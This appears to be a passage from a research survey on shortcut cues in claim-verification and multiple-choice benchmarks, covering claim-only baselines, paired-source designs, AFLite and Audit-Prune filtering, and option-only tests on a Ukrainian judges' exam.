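A bigger concern is that the original figure always supports the claim and the altered version never does, so a classifier that can spot an altered figure doesn't need to read the claim. Ho and colleagues measured how much the edits change each image. Swapping legend or category labels changes little, while flipping a graph or exchanging it for another changes a lot. They don't report how well a classifier does with the evidence alone, which would be the counterpart of the claim-only test.

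Edited text can also be recognisable. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that positive ones became negative and vice versa, with no unnecessary changes. BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could not do this for one-sentence photo captions, where its score of 64.8% was below the 66.7% it would have got by always answering "rewritten".

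Recognising an edit would reveal the label in SciClaimEval, but not in the film reviews, where positive reviews were edited to be negative and negative ones to be positive. Symmetric FEVER avoids the problem by adding a claim that only the altered source supports, and SciClaimEval could do the same.

A competition based on SciClaimEval exposed another shortcut. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 14 participating teams could look at both versions of a table together. When two items have the same claim, one is true and the other false, so a system only has to decide which version fits better. The six top-ranked systems all used this information. The best two got 98.1% of pairs right, compared with 73.8% for the best system that judged each item separately. When the two leading teams tested their own systems without this information on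 the development set, their scores fell from 95.7% to 74.4% and from 94.3% to 82.7%.

The organisers plan to hide the pairing next time. One way would be to release only one version of each claim, chosen at random. The label would still be independent of the wording, so the expected claim-only accuracy would stay at 50%, but the actual accuracy would no longer be exactly 50%. With the test set's 432 paired claims, chance could move it about five points either way. The alternative is to keep both versions and make every system judge one item at a time, without access to the rest.

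Keeping both versions of each table or figure lets one measure pair accuracy, which exposes models that ignore the source. In the original SciClaimEval experiments, one version of LLaVA, an open-weight model that reads images, had a macro-F1 of 48.4 on the test set, about what guessing would give. But it got both verdicts right for only 1.8% of pairs, while independent coin flips would get 25%. It must have given the same verdict on both versions of nearly every table and figure.

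### One source and two claims

Altering a source as long as a novel takes a lot of work, so most builders keep one source and edit the claim instead. The two claims in the resulting minimal pair share most of their words, which removes many cues. But the proof no longer applies, because it assumes the two claims are identical. Whether the claim alone gives away the label now depends on how the edit changes the wording.

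Some edits leave an obvious cue. *SCITAB* (2023) reports that 85 of 100 refuted claims sampled from SciFact simply add a negation such as "not". The subtler edits in *ClimateViz* (2025), a set of claims about climate charts, reverse a trend, exaggerate a number or swap one measurement for another. But they always turn a true claim into a false one. If most true claims about temperature say that it "increased", most of their false partners will say that it "decreased".

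*MuSciClaims* (2025) gives the example of changing "X is stronger than Y" to "Y is stronger than X", which adds no words. A classifier that ignores word order has to give both claims the same score. A language model could still do better than chance, because papers more often report that a drug beat a placebo than the reverse.

A substitute word can also reveal which claim is false by being too ordinary. Suppose a novel's captain hides a map in a barometer, and a model makes the claim false by changing "barometer" to "cupboard". The new word is plausible, but it also comes to mind easily. If the substitute is the more ordinary word in 70% of pairs, a classifier that always picks the claim with the rarer word as true will be right 70% of the time, without any information about the novels.

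An apparent remedy is to randomise the direction of the edit. For half the pairs, the model would write the false claim first and then edit it into a true one. Let q_F be the share of edits from true to false that introduce a more ordinary word, and q_T the same share for edits from false to true. The accuracy of the rule "the rarer word is true" is then

½ + (q_F − q_T) / 2.

If both shares are 70%, the rule is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. But the two kinds of edit are unlikely to be that similar, because a writer can choose any false hiding place but has to restore the barometer to make the claim true. If q_T is 40% and the other share stays at 70%, the rule is right 65% of the time.

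The evidence suggests that this worry is justified. Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit items from SNLI, the set of photo captions with three labels. One group rewrote the hypothesis (the claim) to fit each of the other two labels, and another rewrote the premise (the source) and left the hypothesis alone. A classifier trained on the original hypotheses, without premises, then labelled each set:

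| Test items | Accuracy without the premise |
|---|---|
| Original SNLI items | 69.0% |
| Items with an edited hypothesis | 53.2% |
| Items with an edited premise | 15.4% |

Always guessing the most common label would score about 35%. The edits changed hypotheses from each label to each of the others, but the old cues still worked fairly well on the edited hypotheses. This shows that editing in every direction isn't enough to remove the cues, though it isn't a clean test of randomising because there is no version edited in only one direction for comparison.

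The 15.4% follows from the two-source argument. If the classifier labels the original item correctly, it must be wrong on both edited premises, because they have the other two labels. If it is wrong on the original, it gets one of the two right. Since it is right on 69% of the originals, its accuracy on the edited premises should be (1 − 0.69) / 2, or 15.5%. Across the original and both edits, it averages one third, which is chance for three labels.

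A different remedy is to put the true and false claims through the same process, so that neither is left in its original form. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues came close to testing this in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020). They had professional annotators write 8,500 training items under each of several procedures. In two of these, the annotators started with three copies of the same sentence and edited each to fit its label. The researchers then trained RoBERTa on each set, with and without the premise.

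| What the annotator started from | Without the premise | With the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes | 57.9% | 84.8% |
| Empty boxes, with a whole paragraph as the premise | 48.3% | 78.3% |
| Three copies of a sentence similar to the premise | 45.1% | 82.5% |
| Three copies of the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% |

Having annotators start from a copy of the premise instead of an empty box removed most of the cue, and accuracy with the premise hardly changed. With empty boxes, 231 of the 255 occurrences of "never" were in contradictions, and no word was nearly as concentrated in one label when annotators started from copies. Some annotators worked on several procedures and had received more feedback by the later ones. This may have helped a little, but it can hardly explain a drop of 17 points.

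The 40.4% may understate how much the claim alone still gives away, because 8,500 items is a small training set. Bowman and colleagues ran the same probe on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a model given both texts. The probe scored 34.3%, close to chance, when trained on 8,500 items from ANLI's combined training data, and 53.2% when trained on all 1.1 million.

Another procedure almost produced a two-source dataset. Annotators saw two similar premises and wrote a sentence that was true only of the first. Bowman and colleagues paired each sentence with only the first premise, and a probe that saw the sentence without the premise scored 56.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. If they had also paired the true sentences with the second premise, each would have appeared once as supported and once as unsupported.

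For model-written claims, a second model could also rewrite both claims in a pair without being told which is true. This should remove differences in style, but not differences in content, such as a false claim that names a cupboard where the true one names a barometer. This proposal has not been tested.

### Instructions and monitoring

Many builders ask the model that writes the claims to avoid cues. CLIPPER's prompts asked for true and false claims of matching length and structure. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025) had ChatGPT create false claims by minimally editing true ones, because writing them from scratch might introduce telltale words. Such instructions are easy to add and probably help, but a builder can't assume the model will follow them. Claude ignored some when Pham and colleagues had it write claims directly from whole novels.

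It helps to measure how the true and false claims differ in style and then correct the differences. The false claims in *CaseFacts* (2026), a dataset about court decisions, originally averaged 212 characters and often contained conditions beginning with "unless". A second model pass rewrote them as short general principles, which cut the average to 108 characters and brought their style closer to that of the true claims. But matching the average length doesn't guarantee that the wording matches, and rewriting only the false claims may introduce new patterns.

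Among human-written datasets, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, monitored cues throughout annotation. They collected 87,026 claims that annotators checked against text and tables in Wikipedia, and tracked how strongly words and labels went together. Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information,

nPMI(w, l) = log( P(w, l) / (P(w) P(l)) ) / (−log P(w, l)),

which is 0 when word w and label l are independent and 1 when they only ever occur together. They found no strong association between any word and a label. A claim-only BERT classifier got 58% in five-fold cross-validation, compared with 56% for always answering "supported".

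On FEVER, the corresponding figures were about 62% and 33%, so the classifier eliminated about 43% of the constant answer's errors, compared with about 5% on FEVEROUS. That drop is a large improvement, but accuracy can miss cues in an unbalanced dataset. A word that raises the chance of "supported" from 56% to 75% is a cue, but the best guess is "supported" with or without it. An AUC for supported against refuted claims would show whether such words exist.

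There is some reason to expect surface cues in the claims. Annotators made a third of the claims by altering an earlier one, often by negating it or swapping a name, and these claims are labelled "refuted" more often than chance would predict (nPMI of 0.23). Aly and colleagues don't release the type of each claim, but a classifier might partly infer it from the wording.

It's also unclear how much the monitoring contributed, because nobody collected a version without it for comparison, and FEVEROUS differs from FEVER in other ways that could matter. Its claims are more than twice as long, its annotators passed a stricter selection, and its interface set whether the first claim in each group of three had to be true or false.

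A stronger form of monitoring would train a claim-only classifier during generation. No published claim dataset from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this, though it wouldn't be difficult. After every few hundred pairs, the builder would train the classifier on all the pairs so far, using grouped folds, and check how often it picks the true claim. If it beats chance, the builder would find the words responsible, change the prompt and regenerate those pairs.

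The early checks use few pairs, so they can detect only large cues. Adjusting a prompt until one probe fails may also leave cues that another probe would find, so the final check should probably use a different kind of probe and pairs not used in the adjustments.

### Wrong labels and unusual claims

An edit can fail to produce the intended label, since an edited claim may still be true and an altered source may still support the claim. In the hand check of claims that Claude wrote directly from novels, 11.5% were invalid, often because the supposedly false claim was true. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check each edited SNLI item and discarded about 9% of the data. Two people relabelled 285 items from symmetric FEVER and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time.

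These checks add to the cost. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, and spent $10,778 in total on a few thousand short texts. A novel would cost far more to check, because an event that an editor changes in one chapter may come up again in others. Filtering with a model is cheaper but could bring cues back. *ClimateViz* sends a false claim to two expert reviewers only if the contradiction gets a confidence score above 0.8. If blunt edits pass such a filter more easily than subtle ones, the remaining false claims will be easier to recognise.

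Balanced datasets also differ from the claims people meet in practice. Real claims carry cues too. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports that, on two collections of naturally occurring claims, RoBERTa did better with the claim alone than with the accompanying text, although that text wasn't really evidence. The two-source design removes such cues, but it also affects what the claims are about. Wikipedia's editors mostly revise facts that change often, so nearly half of the claims from VitaminC's real revisions are about quantities, and about 15% are about COVID-19. Aly and colleagues point out that FEVEROUS leaves out claims that take true facts out of context, a common way of misleading people.

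Reducing artefacts may also make a dataset less useful for training, though the results conflict. Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each of their datasets and then on eight other language tasks. It averaged 72.2 on those tasks after training on hypotheses written from scratch, but 69.6 after training on hypotheses edited from copies of the premise, which had far fewer artefacts. The results for VitaminC were more encouraging. A model trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict in only 56% of cases when the evidence changed. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86% and lowered accuracy on FEVER by less than one point.

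## Can a finished benchmark be cleaned by removing or rewriting items?

Those designs only help people who are still building a dataset. People working with an existing benchmark can drop or reword items instead. Dropping takes less work and is safer, because the remaining items keep labels that people have already checked, but the hard part is deciding which items to drop.

### Removing whatever a classifier finds easy

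The best-known method is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which used it to build a set of commonsense problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then tried it on several other datasets. On SNLI it worked like this:

1. Train a language model (RoBERTa) on a random tenth of the items and set those items aside. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers.
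2. Pick 50,000 items at random, train a simple linear classifier on their numbers and labels, and let it label all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of the classifiers' guesses about it that are right.
4. Remove the 10,000 items with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when fewer than 10,000 items score that high.

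In the first round, about 58 of the 64 classifiers label each item, because the others were trained on it. If 52 of those 58 label it correctly, its score is 0.90.

The repetition matters because removing some items changes which of the others are predictable. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of items in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1% on the remaining items, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

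| | All of SNLI | Random subset | AFLite subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa with the premise | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa without the premise | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Accuracy without the premise fell by more than 20 points but stayed well above one third. It is hard to tell how much of a cue is left, because the filtered set has many more neutral items than contradictions, so always choosing the most common label would also beat one third.

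Accuracy with the premise fell even further. AFLite's classifiers use both the premise and the hypothesis here, so they flag any easy item, including those that are easy because the premise clearly settles the answer. For example, the filter removed a sound item whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles." The ten-point drop in human accuracy also suggests that the filter removed many fair questions.

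The choice of model in step 1 matters too. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the evaluation sets of four datasets with each of 18 models separately. After they filtered MultiNLI with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, although most had scored between 80% and 90% before.

The ranking of the models changed with the filter. Some of this is probably noise, since models that all score between 35% and 45% easily swap places. But noise should move models up as well as down, and when the filter used a model's own pretrained version, that model never rose in the ranking, and all but the weakest fell several places.

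Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left items on which human annotators agreed less. A good classifier will usually disagree with the label on a mislabelled item, so the filter tends to keep that item.

### Removing pairs that strengthen a known cue

Audit-Prune, the method that Namjoo and colleagues propose, has a narrower target. It works on benchmarks made of pairs, and it removes the pairs that contribute most to the six surface features in SURFACE6. Each pair gets the score

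b = sum over features of |weight| × |gap|,

where the sum includes only the features on which the pair leans the same way as the dataset as a whole. The gap is the true answer's value minus the false answer's, divided by the feature's standard deviation. The weight is the one that the logistic regression gives to that feature.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that true answers contain more negations and more words on average than false ones. The standard deviations are 0.5 negations and 4 words, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for words.

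| Pair | Negations (true, false) | Words (true, false) | Gaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 12, 8 | +2 and +1 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 |
| B | 1, 0 | 6, 10 | +2 and −1 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| C | 0, 1 | 11, 9 | −2 and +0.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

Pair A is removed first. Pair C, whose negation is in the false answer, is likely to stay and will offset a pair like B. The cleaned set can therefore still contain many negations, as long as they are no longer mostly in the true answers.

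After each removal, Audit-Prune recomputes the gaps, the weights and the cross-validated AUC. It stops removing pairs when the AUC is at or below the user's threshold. It then goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC back above the threshold.

On TruthfulQA's two-choice version, Namjoo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.53. They cut the dataset from 790 pairs to 387, then restored 89, leaving 476. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and accuracy on single answers from 68.9% to 52.2%. They had to recompute the scores after every removal. When they scored the pairs only once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

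The procedure is greedy, so it doesn't always find the largest possible set. It kept 497 pairs with a threshold of 0.57, but 536 with the stricter threshold of 0.56. Those 536 pairs also satisfy the looser threshold, so a better search at 0.57 would have found at least that many.

### How clean are the 476 pairs?

A weak cue probably remains even by the audit's own measure. The 95% interval for the AUC is 0.503 to 0.557 (p = 0.048). The true AUC may be slightly higher than 0.528, because the algorithm tried many versions of the dataset and kept one that did well on this measure.

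A bigger problem is that Namjoo and colleagues clean and audit the set with the same six features. The low AUC shows that the procedure met its target, but other cues could remain. For example, Audit-Prune can't detect "isn't" and "aren't" because they are not on its list of negations. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a low AUC doesn't certify the set as free of leaks. They don't report an obvious independent check, which would be to fine-tune a language model on the 476 pairs without the questions. Chandak and colleagues did this on the full set and got 83%.

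The comparison with AFLite has the same weakness. Namjoo and colleagues ran AFLite on numerical representations of the answers alone, and the AUC at 476 pairs was 0.603. But that AUC is based on the six features, which Audit-Prune targets directly and AFLite doesn't. A fair comparison would need a probe that neither method had used.

The smaller benchmark ranks models in much the same order as the full one. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open-weight models on both versions and got a Spearman correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical order. Random subsets of 476 pairs average 0.961, but 8% of them fall below 0.915, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A high correlation is not necessarily a good sign, because if some models had been exploiting the cue more than others, a clean benchmark should rank them differently. The 14 models also range from small versions of GPT-2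 to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and almost any sensible test would rank the Qwen model above the small GPT-2 models.

The cleaning also changed the benchmark's mix of topics. It kept all 11 pairs in one category about locations and 78 of 100 in the general "misconceptions" category, but only 1 of 10 about politics and 3 of 16 about nutrition. Having fewer pairs also makes scores less precise, with the margin of error growing from 3.5 to 4.5 points for a model that gets about half the pairs right.

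### Do classifiers learn less of the cue from the cleaned set?

Namjoo and colleagues retrained all nine classifiers on the cleaned set and on random subsets of the same size, then tested them on the 131 new pairs with reversed cues. Several of the classifiers had scored below chance on these pairs after training on TruthfulQA. The table gives the share of reversed pairs in which each classifier picked the true answer. The p-values compare the results of training on the full set and on the cleaned one.

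| Classifier built on | Trained on all 790 pairs | Random 476 (average) | Cleaned 476 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% | <0.001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% | <0.001 |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% | 0.008 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% | 0.011 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% | 0.21 |
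| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 44.4% | 63.4% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 0.85 |
| The six features only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Five of the nine models improved significantly, or three after correcting for nine tests. Namjoo and colleagues note that the others were mostly doing well already, but this doesn't explain Qwen2.5-0.5B, which started at 47.3% and barely changed. The results look better when compared with the random subsets, which control for the smaller amount of training data. All nine models did better with the cleaned pairs than with the average random subset, although the difference for Qwen2.5-0.5B is under a point.

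Cleaning clearly helped but did not fully solve the problem. The Llama and BGE-large classifiers still picked the false answer more than half the time, which suggests they had still learned some of the cue.

In the last row, a classifier trained on the cleaned set's six features gets none of the reversed pairs right, though it should get about half if the set contained no cue at all. A likely reason is that the classifier picks the higher-scoring answer in each pair, however small the difference. The reversed pairs have very strong cues, so even a tiny leftover weight on negation is enough to make it choose the wrong answer every time. A cue can therefore be too weak to matter on the benchmark itself and still cause a classifier to fail completely on other data.

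On the 131 pairs with natural wording, none of the nine changed significantly. Their average fell from 62.9% with the full set to 60.6% with the cleaned one, and most of that loss also occurs with random subsets (61.4%). But these pairs also contain cues, since the six-feature classifier trained on the cleaned set got 67.9% of them right without any world knowledge, more than any of the nine.

### Removing what one model can guess

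Another way to clean a benchmark is to hide the source, ask a language model for the answers and drop every item it gets right. This doesn't require knowing which cues are present. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this method on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Each item has four options, and the question is treated as the source, so it is the part hidden from the model.

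One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong options is "perform various everyday transactions". In Ukrainian, the two differ by one short word, and neither is noticeably longer or more negative. But someone who knows the civil code will recognise "minor" as the legal term, even without seeing the question.

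Simple rules score only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on this exam. Always choosing the first option gets 28.9%, and choosing the one with the most words gets 30.1%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3% when shown only the options.

Ovcharov also searched 280,059 texts of Ukrainian legislation for each option, to see whether the correct options were quotations. In 19.6% of the questions, exactly one option appeared in the texts, and it was correct 65.1% of the time. Ovcharov reports this as an accuracy of 12.8% and concludes that quotation isn't the explanation, but that figure counts all the other questions as wrong. Guessing on those would raise overall accuracy to about 33%, higher than any of the simple rules, so quotation may explain part of the leak.

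To clean the exam, Ovcharov showed Haiku each set of options in eight random orders and dropped the question if Haiku was right at least five times. Random guessing would cause 2.7% of questions to be dropped. Haiku got 1,419 questions right all eight times, while random guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one. The filter kept 8,128 questions, about two thirds of the exam.

On those questions, Haiku's score without the question fell to 20.4%. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32.0%.

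The filter found questions that leak their answers. On a sample of the dropped questions, 11 of the 12 other models scored between 52% and 79%. But removing a third of the questions lowered GPT-5.6's score by only about nine points. It scored 78.9% on the dropped questions and roughly 60% on the whole exam, weighting the dropped and kept questions by number.

Haiku's 20.4% is weak evidence of how clean the remaining questions are, because Ovcharov selected questions that Haiku had failed to guess. The filter also seems to penalise models for being similar to Haiku, since those that chose the same options tended to lose more from the filtering, though the correlation is only 0.58 without one outlier. Phang and colleagues found a similar effect with AFLite.

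Filtering with several models might help, and Ovcharov recommends choosing them from different companies. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) used three models to filter reading questions, dropping a question if two of the three could answer it without the passage. Qwen3-8B, a small model not used in the filtering, still got 33% of the remaining questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. But all three filtering models came from Google, so this result doesn't test Ovcharov's advice.

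### Habit or content?

A model that always picks the same letter can also beat 25%, if the right answer is often at that letter. Llama 3.1 8B picked A on 92% of the filtered questions and scored 29.2%, and A was the right answer to 29% of them. Ovcharov corrects for this by computing what the model's habit alone would earn:

habit score = q_A × p_A + q_B × p_B + q_C × p_C + q_D × p_D,

where q is how often the model picks a letter and p is how often that letter is right. For Llama, this comes to 28.7%, which leaves half a point. For GPT-5.6 the habit score is 25.0%, so 26.5 points remain. Sonnet has 8.1 points left, and no other model in the original group has more than 1.5.

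Rotating the answer position gives a cleaner test. The tester asks each question four times, with the right option at A, then B, then C, then D. A model that ignores what the options say will be right at A exactly as often as it picks A, and likewise for the other letters. Since it picks one letter each time, the four accuracies add up to 100% and average 25%, however strongly it favors one letter. An average above 25% therefore means that the model is using the content of the options.

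On 400 of the filtered questions, Sonnet was right 12% of the time when the correct answer was at A and 65% when it was at D, so its choices depended strongly on the answer's position. But it averaged 36% across the four positions, above the 25% expected from guessing, so its choices also depended on what the options said. GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias and averaged 50%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27%, which is within the margin of error of guessing.

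The same method works for pairs of claims. If the test shows each pair in both orders, a model that always picks the first claim will be right exactly once per pair.

Memory is the remaining explanation to rule out, because the exam and its answers have been public since July 2024. When Ovcharov tested more models in November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 24 points left after the habit correction and GPT-5.4 had 10.5. Ovcharov then hid one wrong option per question and asked the models to reproduce it, which they couldn't do from knowledge of the law because an examiner had invented the wrong options. Gemini reproduced 8.6% of the hidden options almost word for word, so it has probably seen some of the exam. But it was no better at guessing the answers to those questions than to the others. That estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from 20 points worse to 14 points better), so memory could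 still play some part. Knowledge of Ukrainian law seems the more likely source of most of the score.

### Why the two results differ

Audit-Prune and Ovcharov's filter both delete items, but by different criteria. Audit-Prune deletes items to balance countable features between true and false answers. If negations are equally common in both, counting them helps no model, however strong. Ovcharov's filter deletes items that Haiku can guess, whatever the reason, but a model that knows more law can guess some of the remaining items.

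Neither method would do well on the other's dataset. The judges' exam would nearly pass a surface audit already, so Audit-Prune would find little to remove and GPT-5.6 could still guess the answers. On TruthfulQA, a strong model can reject many of the myths without seeing the question, so a filter based on guessing would mostly delete pairs because they are well known. Balepur and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked for shortcuts in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On one of them, the apparent share of items with a shortcut fell from 83% to 6% once they set aside the cases in which models had worked out the original question. Deleting every guessable item would have removed most of that benchmark to fix a fault in very few items.

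Ovcharov also contrasts deleting items with deleting a cue from the text of every item. Deleting the cue worked in a study of British employment tribunals, where researchers removed the phrases that gave away the outcome and their models' predictions hardly got worse. Cues can rarely be deleted from true/false claims in this way, because deleting a word such as "not" also changes whether the claim is true.

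The pruning experiments by Brown and colleagues also support targeting known cues. For VSI-Bench, their set of questions about videos of rooms, they wrote filters by hand for each type of question, for example to remove questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. The filters removed 54% of the questions. A model fine-tuned on similar questions then scored 32.0% without the video, down from 44.7%, and 48.7% with it, down from 57.1%. The gap grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, while removing as many questions at random left it at 12.4. Automatic pruning, which repeatedly removed the questions that a trained probe found most predictable, widened the gap only to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. On MMMU, where success without the images depends mostly on knowledge, automatic pruning did no better than random removal.

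Brown and colleagues also found that which questions are removed depends largely on the probe. Their language model and random forest together flagged 1,132 questions, with only 68 in common, though the two probes ranked questions by different scores and removed different numbers of them. They conclude that there is no single correct pruned set. They didn't rerun their test on the pruned benchmark, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns in the answers.

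### Rewriting the wrong answers

If wrong options are easy to spot because they don't sound like real law, one could replace them with real law. Ovcharov tried this on 197 questions, using correct answers to other questions from the same field, matched for type and length. Sonnet's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. Its score with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

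The replacements pushed the score below 25% because Ovcharov chose wrong answers that resembled the question. Such answers also resemble one another, so the three wrong options formed a group and the right one stood out. Sonnet apparently tended to pick from the group. Choosing replacements that resembled the right answer didn't bring the score to 25% either, and Ovcharov found no rule that did.

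When true/false pairs are rewritten, a score well below 50% matters as much as one well above it, because a cheat could simply pick the other option each time. Ovcharov applies the same reasoning to questions with four options, calling a score of 16.8% as exploitable as one of 38.6%. That is an exaggeration, since ruling out Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three would get only 27.7%. A classifier trained to find the odd one out might do much better, but Ovcharov didn't train one.

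Having a model write new wrong options may not help either. When Sonnet wrote them for 113 questions, it scored 38.1% without seeing the question, compared with 27.4% on the human-written originals. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance, but it would be sensible not to test a model on options it wrote.

Rewriting can also introduce unrelated faults. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which Balepur and colleagues had three language models repair TruthfulQA questions that broke the usual rules for writing exam questions. The share of questions with at least two faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the revised questions gained a new fault. These figures are rough because an automatic checker counted the faults.

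### Options that give nothing away

Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams, and found no leak. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet each got 22.8% of its 1,655 four-option questions right when shown only the options. When also shown the questions, GPT-5.6 got 80.8% right.

The difference is in the format. A LEXam question lists several numbered statements, and the options are combinations such as "i and iii". The longest option in the set has 33 characters. A model shown only "i and iii" can't use its knowledge of the law, because it has no statement to judge.

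Numbering the statements and offering combinations such as "i and iii" as answers works well for exams, but it wouldn't fix a benchmark like CLIPPER. LEXam's statements are part of the question, so hiding the question hides them too. When the test is about a novel, we hide the book instead, and the model must still see the claims to judge them, so numbering them would not remove any cues in their wording.
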